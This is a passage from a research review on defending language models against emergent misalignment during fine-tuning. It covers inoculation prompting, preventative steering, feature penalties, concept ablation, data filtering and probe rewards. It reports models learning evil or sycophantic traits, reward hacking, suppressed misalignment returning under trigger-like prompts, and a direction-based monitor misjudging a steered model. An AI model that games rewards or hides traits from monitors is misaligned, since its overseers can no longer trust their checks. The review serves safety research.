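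Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure on it to change its general character. Developers already use the method. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning.

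### How well the two methods work

Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on 4,681 conversations in which the assistant gives malicious answers to ordinary questions. In one, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolation. For inoculation prompting, they picked one of three evil instructions at random for each example. After training, each model answered each of 20 questions ten times, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer for evil from 0 to 100.

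| Starting model | Training data | No defence | Steering | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Moderately evil | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Original | Strongly evil | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Already strongly evil | Strongly evil | 91.4 | 30.4 | 90.7 |

The two methods protected the original model about equally well, but only steering helped a model that had already learned the trait. Compared with further training with no defence, steering lowered that model's score by 61.0 points, while prompts lowered it by 0.7. This fits the toy model, in which $c$ settles at the same value wherever it starts. At every strength tested on both starting models, steering's effect on the already evil model's score was within 2.8 points of its effect on the original's.

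A single fixed instruction works better than a random choice of three. It almost completely stopped the original model from learning the trait, leaving its score at 1.7, compared with 75.7 when instructions were chosen from a set of ten. Even single instructions removed little of a trait the model already had. After a model that scored 34.3 was trained further on moderately evil data, its score was 30.3 with no defence, 25.5 on average with single instructions, and 2.1 with steering.

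The added direction has to match the unwanted trait. With a random vector of the same length, the evil score stayed at 98% of its undefended level, and with a sycophancy direction it stayed at 95%. Prompts stating random facts left it at 97%. Steering therefore does more than disturb training or give the model an arbitrary cue to associate with the bad answers. Sycophancy prompts were an exception, with final evil scores ranging from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording.

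The models still partly associated the trait with the training context. Grant and colleagues used the same system prompt (a general instruction that precedes the conversation) in training and testing. When they tested with a different one, the steered model's score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. A developer who tested only with the second system prompt would have concluded that both defences were almost perfect.

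### The cost in harmless learning

A defence is of little use if it also stops the model from learning what the developer wants to teach. To measure this cost, Grant and colleagues rewrote every evil answer in capital letters and trained on the result. A selective defence would block the evil and let the model learn the capitals. They measured capitals on a separate set of questions, as the share of letters in upper case:

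| Defence | Evil score | Capitals learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 99.4% |
| Steering, $\epsilon=1$ | 61.1 | 97.2% |
| Steering, $\epsilon=2$ | 32.5 | 50.8% |
| Steering, $\epsilon=3$ | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, $\epsilon=9$ | 1.4 | 9.0% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 99.5% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 54.8% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Grant and colleagues used this test to choose the main settings, so the loss of capitals is similar at $\epsilon=2$ and with three prompts by design. More importantly, no setting blocked most of the evil behaviour while leaving the capitals intact. One possible reason is that every training example was both evil and capitalised, so the model could learn to associate the two habits jointly with the added vector or prompt. Real training data usually contain some examples of the desired behaviour without the unwanted trait, which might reduce the loss of desired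 behaviour.

For prompts, how much of the wanted trait is lost also depends on the training recipe. Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with Spanish and capitals on Qwen2.5-7B, using answers translated into Spanish. Under their usual recipe, which also trains the model to predict the user's text and the instruction, the model learned only 35% of the capitalisation with the Spanish prompt. Training on the assistant's answers alone raised this to 92%, and the full recipe of Tan and colleagues raised it to 98%. On the capitalised evil data, however, the model still learned only 39% with that full recipe and a single evil prompt.

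Steering can interfere much less with learning when the desired lesson is different from the unwanted trait. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to hallucinate, or make things up. Adding a hallucination direction during training, known as preventative steering, brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%. Subtracting the direction from the finished model left accuracy at only 37% for the same reduction in hallucination. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering did not.

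### What steering does to the training signal

To find out why steering works, Grant and colleagues measured which way training was pushing the activations. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\mathbf{h}$, is the direction of change that would increase the loss fastest. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes roughly the opposite way. They compared this push with the evil direction:

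$$C=\cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{h}},\ \mathbf{v}\right)$$

Training pushes the model towards evil when $C$ is positive and away from it when $C$ is negative. The measure is approximate because training changes the activations indirectly, through the weights.

At the start of training on strongly evil data, the average was +0.0122 with no defence, −0.0214 with steering and +0.0023 with evil prompts. Steering reversed the push towards evil, as steering of 3 did in the toy model, and evil prompts reduced it by about 80%. The values are small because most of the gradient comes from other things the model needs to predict, such as grammar and subject matter.

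The loss changed as the toy model suggests. Adding a little of the evil direction made the data easier to predict, and the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75. Training's push on the trait changed sign just below that strength. Beyond it, steering supplied more of the trait than was needed to fit the data, so the loss rose and training pushed against the trait. At $\epsilon=2$, the loss was higher than with no steering. Evil prompts also reduced the loss, which fits the explanation that they make bad answers less surprising.

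But the toy model also fails to predict an important result. At a strength of 1, the initial push already pointed away from evil, yet the trained model had an evil score of 63.3. So reversing the initial push along this one direction is not enough to stop the model from learning the trait.

Grant and colleagues tested the role of the push by editing the gradient directly. At every layer and for every token, they forced its component along the evil direction to point away from evil or towards it, or removed the component altogether. These runs made only one pass through the data, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones:

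| Defence | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from evil | Component removed | Forced towards evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 89.6 | 96.1 |
| Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 |
| Prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 90.7 |

The direction of the push clearly has a causal effect. Forcing it towards evil produced a score of 97.7 after training on harmless data, while the same edits along a random direction did almost nothing to an undefended model. But the edits are crude. Forcing the push towards evil cut the coherence of the undefended model's answers from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing it away from evil for three passes produced gibberish.

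Removing the gradient's component along the evil direction reduced steering's protection from 66.4 points to 46.4, so about 30% of the protection depended on that component. The rest probably survives because steering changes the input to every later layer, and therefore also the model's errors and the rest of the gradient. By Grant and colleagues' figures, less than 8% of the change in the gradient (measured by its squared size) lay along the evil direction, so removing that component left most of the change in place.

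The undefended model learned the trait almost as well with the component removed, which means that it can learn evil from the data through other directions. The protection from prompts did not depend on this component.

A developer who steers with a direction during fine-tuning needs some other way to check the result. After fine-tuning on the evil data, the unsteered model's activations had moved 5.7 units towards evil, while the steered model's had moved 7.0 units away. A monitor that read only this direction would rate the steered model as less evil than the original, although the steered model's behavioural score for evil was 33.3 and the original's was 0.

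### Other traits and models

Grant and colleagues repeated the comparison on other traits and models, choosing the strength of each defence with the capitals test:

| Model and trait | No defence | Steering | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, evil | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |
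| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

Inoculation prompts did better than steering in four of the five cases, but the comparison is not quite fair. On Llama, the steering was gentler than the prompt, since the steered model learned 97% of the capitals and the inoculated model learned 83%. Stronger steering reduced Llama's evil score to 23.1. The failure on hallucination is harder to explain by weak steering, because the strength there was already 9.

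The gradient measure can help a developer predict such failures before training, since it takes only a few hundred examples to compute. It correctly predicted that the evil direction would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy direction would barely protect against evil. On Qwen3-4B, training on hallucination data already pushed away from the hallucination direction before any steering, so steering had nothing to reverse, and it failed. But on Qwen2.5-7B, steering reversed the push for hallucination and still gave little protection, so a favourable measurement does not guarantee that steering will work.

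Steering also depends on finding a suitable direction, which can be difficult in a model with strong safety training. When Grant and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to be evil, it gave no evil answers in 1,000 attempts. The direction they extracted separated refusals from normal answers, and steering with it did not protect the model. They got a working direction by running evil answers written by Qwen2.5-14B through Qwen3-4B and recording its activations.

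Inoculation prompting has a worse version of the same problem, because the prompt must bring out the trait. Riché and colleagues tested three cases where the prompt could not do this: hate speech that the model refused to write, a cipher it did not know, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Prompts were among the worst methods compared, while preventative steering worked well in two of the three cases.

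The paper's own method, the *inoculation adapter*, replaces the vector with a small set of LoRA weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. The developer attaches these weights, keeps them fixed during fine-tuning, and removes them afterwards. It was among the best methods in all three cases. Across nine combinations of model and traits, the simplest version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the desired one than steering or prompts did. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is unclear how much better adapters are overall.

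### Traits that come back

A model that scores low on a trait after inoculation prompting may have learned to show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned again when they saw the inoculation prompt. Harmless prompts of a similar form also triggered the misalignment, even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

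Riché and colleagues saw the same thing with prompts such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." Their simplest adapter left no new triggers of this kind in three test cases. They think this is because the model can't encounter the adapter after training, but any user can write something that resembles the inoculation prompt.

Internal measures may help find these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activations that different prompts produce just before the model answers. The closer a prompt's activations were to those produced by the inoculation context, the more strongly the suppressed behaviour returned. Activation similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than text similarity did. A developer could therefore rank many candidate prompts by how close their activations are to those from the inoculation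 context, and run behavioural tests on the closest ones first.

### Side effects on refusal

Steering against one trait can also change unrelated safety behaviour. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured the models' *attack success rate* on HarmBench, which is the share of its harmful requests that a model fulfils. The table compares no steering with a strength of 3:

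| Steering against | Model | Attack success, without → with steering | Trait score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

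Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, and the answers remained coherent. A developer who checked only general ability and hallucination would have missed the effect on safety.

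A plausible explanation is that the hallucination direction overlaps with a direction that shifts the model from declining to answering, because a model that invents a fact is answering when it should have admitted ignorance. If steering makes the model too willing to answer, training would compensate by making it decline more often. That could also make it refuse harmless requests. Tang and colleagues did not test for such refusals, since they used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

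Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the 14B Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench did not change, compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, and the StrongREJECT score improved, falling from 67% to 61%.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The HarmBench percentages are consistent with a set of 159 requests. If so, successful attacks on Llama rose from 13 to 19 under sycophancy steering, and those on the smaller Qwen model fell from 115 to 7 under hallucination steering. The rise in Llama could easily be chance. The fall in Qwen is far too large to be chance variation among the requests, though a repeated run might give a somewhat different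 figure.

Much of that fall may also reflect steering undoing damage from fine-tuning. Without steering, models trained on hallucination data fulfilled far more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy data, so the hallucination data had probably weakened refusal. Tang and colleagues did not measure attack success in the original models, so it is unclear whether steering made them safer than they were before fine-tuning or only undid the damage.

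## Can unwanted features be blocked in training or filtered out of the data?

Blocking unwanted features during fine-tuning can prevent most emergent misalignment in small open models, at least in short training runs. Besides using preventative steering, a developer can penalise the model for strengthening a feature, delete a direction from the activations throughout training, or remove the examples that would strengthen the feature. All of these methods depend on finding the right features, and a model can sometimes learn the same trait through other features.

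### A penalty on selected features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that applies only to features with a tested effect on misalignment. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and a sparse autoencoder of about 131,000 features for layer 20 of 32. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on wrong financial advice until it was misaligned. They then searched for features in much the same way as the search that found GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, with two main differences. They started with the 250 features whose activity fell most as well as the 250 whose activity rose most. They also ranked features by how well steering reduced misalignment in the misaligned model, not only by how well it induced misalignment in the original. They kept the 20 features with the strongest effects.

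They then fine-tune the original model again with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max\big(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max\big(0,\,z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. The average is over the tokens of the training answers. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activity of 0.5 in the original model, raising it to 0.8 in training adds 0.09 to the sum, while lowering it to 0.2 adds nothing.

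Without the penalty, fine-tuning on wrong financial advice produced a misalignment rate of 40% on 29 prompts not used in the search. With $\lambda=1{,}000$ the rate was 21%, with little loss of coherence. With $\lambda=100{,}000$ it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing all layers above the penalised one worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping incoherence near its unpenalised level.

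The 20 features came from financial data alone, yet they also worked on six other datasets, including health advice and code with security flaws. On average, a penalty of $\lambda=13{,}000$ reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and success at the intended task fell by 4.14% of its original value. The intended task was to give wrong advice on the training subject, so the model had to keep the narrow bad behaviour while losing the broad one, a combination few developers would ask for. The trade-off may look slightly better than it is, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared penalty strengths on the same 29 prompts they used for the final scores.

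How much penalising features reduces misalignment depends on which features are chosen and how many. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce it, and penalising the 20 whose activity had shifted most reduced it only partly. Misalignment dropped sharply when the penalised set grew from 10 to 13, but penalising the three added features alone did little. The trait therefore seems to depend on a group of features rather than a single one that a developer could switch off.

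### Misalignment returns with longer training

These results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two passes with $\lambda=3{,}000$, the misalignment rate was about 32%. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features were still blocked, and a developer monitoring only those features would not have detected the problem.

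A toy model with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength of a trait is $T=f_1+0.3f_2$, both features start at 0, and the model fits the training data best when $T=2$. Training strengthens $f_1$ faster because it has more effect on $T$. If a penalty holds $f_1$ at 0, $f_2$ can still grow until it supplies the whole trait, but learning is about 12 times slower. When an unblocked model has learned 95% of the trait, the blocked one has learned only 22%. The penalty therefore looks effective in a short run, even though the model would still learn the trait if training continued long enough.

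Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered other explanations, including that later layers learned to produce misalignment without any signal from layer 20. But misalignment also returned when they froze the later layers. They also replaced each generated token's layer-20 activation with the one from the original model, leaving the later layers unchanged. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, so the signal was already present at layer 20.

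Alternatively, the features may have changed meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer acted on what it was meant to. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, but this is only weak evidence against such a change, because it could do so even if some of its features now played a different role.

The best evidence that the misalignment returned through different features comes from a second search, run on the model where it had returned, which found 20 features with about 60% as much effect under steering as the original set. Training again with an expanded set of 100 features kept misalignment lower at every penalty strength but did not eliminate it. A developer could repeat this cycle, but each round requires a new search and a behavioural test that detects the failure.

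### Deleting a direction throughout training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in July 2025, prevents the later layers from using a chosen direction at all. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, the developer replaces each activation during training with

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

and stops doing so when training ends. Suppose $\mathbf{v}=(0.6,0.8)$ and an activation is (3,1). Its projection onto $\mathbf{v}$ is $3\times0.6+1\times0.8=2.6$. Subtracting $2.6\,\mathbf{v}=(1.56,2.08)$ leaves (1.44,−1.08), whose projection onto $\mathbf{v}$ is zero. If training moves the original activation along $\mathbf{v}$ to (3.6,1.8), the result is still (1.44,−1.08). Moving along $\mathbf{v}$ therefore can't reduce the training loss, so training has no reason to do it. With several directions, the developer removes the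 whole subspace that they span.

Casademunt and colleagues took candidate directions from sparse autoencoders and from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), removing the principal-component directions reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Insecure code is a weak trigger in models of this size. Drake and Eberstadt measured a 6.6% misalignment rate after training the same Qwen model on it without a defence, so a tenfold reduction would be a drop of about six percentage points.

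Nadaf tested the idea on a stronger trigger for misalignment, fine-tuning on bad advice. The persona directions were extracted from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers on 83 questions from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%.

The model also stopped giving bad advice on the training subject, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Models trained with BLOCK-EM, by contrast, kept almost all of their narrow behaviour. Many developers would welcome the loss of the bad advice, but it leaves open whether the model could still have learned something useful from the same data. Nadaf also trained a model on harmless data with the directions removed, and it kept a perfect score. This is only weak evidence that useful learning survives, because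 the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate. Anything that makes answers look more aligned will raise the score on harmless tasks and lower it on harmful ones.

The information available to later layers seems to matter more than the directions in which the weights can change. When Nadaf left the activations unchanged and removed the same directions from the weight gradient, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in a matching run without the edit. The same kind of edit made almost no difference to Grant and colleagues' undefended model.

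Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction from the activations during training, which is different from deleting the direction, can strengthen the trait it was meant to prevent. Drake and Eberstadt steered activations away from misalignment in this way while training all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7B model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model, averaged over three seeds each. Steering along random directions gave rates at or below those from ordinary training. The toy account of preventative steering predicts this reversal. If the data fit best when $c+s=2$ and the developer sets $s=-2$, the model's own component $c$ settles at 4. When the developer stops steering, $c$ is still 4, whereas it would have been 2 without steering.

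Drake and Eberstadt suggest that removing a direction works when harmful intent is hidden in the training data, as in insecure code, and backfires when the harm is explicit. Nadaf's result does not fit this explanation well, because deletion worked even though the harmful advice was explicit. The type of operation more likely explains the difference, but the training method may also contribute, since Nadaf used LoRA and Drake and Eberstadt did not.

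Deletion can still miss directions that nobody identified. Drake and Eberstadt extracted one misalignment direction for each of four datasets: insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. They rescaled the activations so that a few high-variance entries could not dominate the comparison. Directions from different datasets had cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for directions from repeated runs on the code data. After a model had been trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code direction did not reduce it. BLOCK-EM's features transferred between datasets much better, perhaps because 20 features cover more of what the datasets share than one direction does.

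An independent test on another problem also had limited success. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines the biases that narrow training, such as training on documents containing false facts, leaves in a model's activations. Deleting five directions at the middle layer during fine-tuning reduced these biases modestly, but substantial bias remained in every model.

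### Scoring the data before training

A developer who can tell which examples would strengthen a feature could remove them and train normally. Judging examples by how harmful they look is a poor substitute. In full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt found no simple relation between the two:

| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
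| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Reckless sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

A score based on the model's internals did better. It measured how much the training loss changed when the model was steered towards misalignment, and it ranked the four datasets correctly. With only four datasets, a random ranking would be right one time in 24.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) scored groups of examples within a much larger dataset. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into a product called Silico. In its announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire describes the work as a way to find out what a dataset will teach a model before training on it.

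The method uses preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Bhalla and colleagues pass both answers through the model and a sparse autoencoder. They group related features, and separately group examples whose answers involve similar concepts. For example $i$ and feature group $m$, they compute a number $u_{i,m}$. Each feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise, and $u_{i,m}$ is the average over the group. The score for a set of examples $B$ is

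$$\Delta_m=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in B}\,[u_{i,m}]-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B}\,[u_{i,m}]$$

Suppose that, among pairs of answers to requests for crime fiction, a feature for compliance is active only in the chosen answer in 60% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 10%. The average difference is 0.5. If the average difference is 0.1 in the rest of the data, the score is 0.4, which suggests that training will encourage compliance with such requests in particular.

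They tested the predictions on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, using Llama 3.1 8B. The scores explained 90% of the variance in how feature groups changed after training. A second version, which looks for effects limited to particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. The method therefore predicts feature changes well on prompts from the same dataset, but these figures don't measure how well it predicts behaviour elsewhere.

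The search found real problems. Some chosen answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and training on Dolci made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Other groups of examples taught the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, or to add links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics. Nobody had to name these traits in advance or train a misaligned copy, as BLOCK-EM requires. But someone has to read the groups and decide which traits are unwanted. The examples must also exist before training, which isn't the case in reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

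Finding a problem proved easier than removing it. Goodfire says that training on the "debugged" data improved both safety and general performance. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, however, filtering was less reliable than changing the reward with a feature score, the only method that fairly consistently increased refusal of harmful requests without also increasing refusal of harmless ones. Filtering can remove examples that train a model to comply, but the model can then learn only as much refusal as the remaining examples contain.

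Filtering can also remove too much or too little. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning individual formatting habits, such as bold text or emoji. When they used a linear probe to choose which tokens to drop, the other formatting habits declined too, so the probe was apparently detecting a general style. Filtering with autoencoder features was more specific but reduced the targeted habit less, possibly because the autoencoder splits a habit into several features and the filter covered only some of them.

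Even the best intervention only partly reduced the traits tied to particular prompts, and only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. In one case, the researchers used text patterns to filter out examples of objectionable fan fiction, but training still made the model more willing to write it. They found many more such examples in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage. They attribute the result to the model having already learned the behaviour, which related examples in the preference data then strengthened again.

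Their most successful demonstration used an artificial trait. They altered 5% of the training data so that answers mentioned goblins, which led the model to mention them in about half of its answers on a set of standard tasks. Their interventions greatly reduced that share. Mentions of goblins are easy to target because a few specific words identify them. Dropping individual tokens worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence.

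A data filter may not need to catch every bad example to prevent emergent misalignment. If half of 1,000 examples are wrong and a filter removes 90% of those, 50 wrong examples remain among 550, or about 9%. That is well below the 25% at which bad health advice made GPT-4o misaligned in Wang and colleagues' mixing experiment.

### Comparison with simpler defences

Instead of searching for features, a developer could add a KL penalty or mix harmless examples into the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, using Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table averages their results over the four datasets. The "narrow" column shows how often the model gave misaligned answers on the training subject, a rate they wanted to preserve.

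| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty on total change in activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| 5% harmless data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% harmless data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

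The penalty on total change had no effect at the strength tested, so BLOCK-EM's success probably depends on penalising particular features. The KL penalty worked well against misalignment but can prevent legitimate learning. When Kaczér and colleagues taught the model arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, it reached 30–38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning but only 0–1% with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

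The selected harmless data gave the best balance. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well each candidate answer $d$ fits an aligned model and several misaligned ones:

$$s_d=\frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss per token and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that limits the effect of very low losses. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores 0.5. Misaligned models are unusually bad at predicting high-scoring answers, so training on those answers works against misalignment. The method also drops refusals, which had made the model's general answers less coherent. Like BLOCK-EM, it requires misaligned models, but it needs only their output probabilities, not knowledge of which features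 carry the trait. It worked on insecure code even though the misaligned models had been trained on advice.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM preserved performance on the intended task better than a KL penalty did for the same reduction in misalignment. They did not compare it with mixing in harmless data. We can't tell which method is better from the 93% reduction with BLOCK-EM and the roughly 95% reduction with selected data, because the two results come from different models, questions and judges. Nadaf compared deleting chosen directions with deleting random subspaces, which shows that the choice of directions matters, but not that deletion works better than a KL penalty. Bhalla and colleagues mainly compared filtering with other ways of acting on the same concepts. DPO already includes a form of KL penalty, and the unwanted behaviours appeared despite it.

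Stopping training early is simpler still, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that it avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. When checkpoints were unavailable, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Developers using BLOCK-EM would also have reason to stop early, because it gradually fails as training continues.

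## Can an internal feature serve as the reward in reinforcement learning?

A probe's score can serve as the main reward in reinforcement learning. In two experiments, training on the score improved a model by measures other than the probe, but in a third the score rose while the answers got worse. The main reason to use a probe is that it costs less than checking claims directly. A program can check a sum almost instantly, but checking a long biography means looking up every date and name. In their announcement of the method, Prasad and colleagues note that human experts and models with web search are too slow and expensive for the number of checks that reinforcement learning needs. If a model's activations already carry a calibrated signal of whether a claim is true, a probe can read it for a fraction of the price.

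Prasad and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model might make false claims while its activations contain evidence against them. The model may not treat accurate recall as the task, since it also writes fiction. Post-training may have rewarded confident answers, or the model may compute the evidence somewhere that has little effect on its output. They did not test these explanations, but all three fit the earlier distinction between information a probe can decode and information a model uses.

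### From a factual claim to a reward

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 20,000 questions that invite long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. To get labels for the probes, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, check about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers. An average answer contained 65 claims, of which Gemini judged 15 false. The training loop then runs as follows:

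1. **Find the claims.** A probe on layer 20 marks which neighbouring tokens belong to the same checkable claim.
2. **Estimate which are false.** Another probe reads activations from layers 20 and 30 across each claim and gives a probability that it is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go to the next step.
3. **Respond to them.** In a separate context, the model sees its text with one claim flagged. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
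4. **Score the responses.** One probe estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error, and another the probability that a retraction withdrew the right claim. During training, all the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text.

A retraction only has to identify the error, while a correction also has to supply the truth. To stop the model from always choosing the easier option, the reward favours corrections:

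$$r_{\text{correct}}=\operatorname{clip}(p_{\text{fixed}}),\qquad r_{\text{retract}}=0.65\,\operatorname{clip}(p_{\text{retracted}}-\lambda)$$

Here "clip" limits a value to between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty $\lambda$ rises when retractions exceed 40% of the responses and falls when they make up less. With $\lambda=0.1$, a retraction that the probe scores at 0.9 earns 0.52, which is less than a correction scored at 0.7 earns. Gemma also judges each response in words. Illegible responses earn −0.2, vague ones earn 0, and corrections that are not specific enough earn at most 0.65.

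The penalty seems to have been necessary. After 60 training steps, the model correctly retracted 50% of the false claims the monitor caught but fixed fewer than 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The combined share had hardly changed, but more responses gave the right answer.

### What the 58% consists of

On 999 test questions, the whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For this result, the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, took the action that most of them chose, and used the response with the highest probe score for that action. The reduction has three parts, shown here with averages over three training runs:

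| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections placed in the text as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Claims successfully corrected or retracted no longer counted | 7.4 | 13 points |

The model itself therefore hallucinates only 10% less, and a developer who released it without the probes would get only that reduction. The largest part of the total reduction comes from corrections in the text, which stop the model from building on the corrected errors and so lead to fewer false claims later in the answer. This effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. According to Prasad and colleagues, placing the untrained model's own corrections in the text reduces later false claims by about 25%.

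Comparing the trained model with the untrained model inside the same system is a fairer measure of what training adds. The untrained model achieved a total reduction of about 31%. In a single run, ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions raised this to 39%, but did not make the model hallucinate less on its own. Reinforcement learning was clearly better than both. Choosing the best of 32 responses contributed little, since the per-run results imply a reduction of about 57% with a single response.

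The last 13 points also need some care, because a correction follows the false claim without deleting it, so a reader still sees the error. With corrections in the text, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false (precision 0.85), and it flagged 56% of the false claims (recall 0.56). Of every 100 false claims, the monitor misses 44, and the model corrects about 12, retracts about 20 and mishandles the remaining 24.

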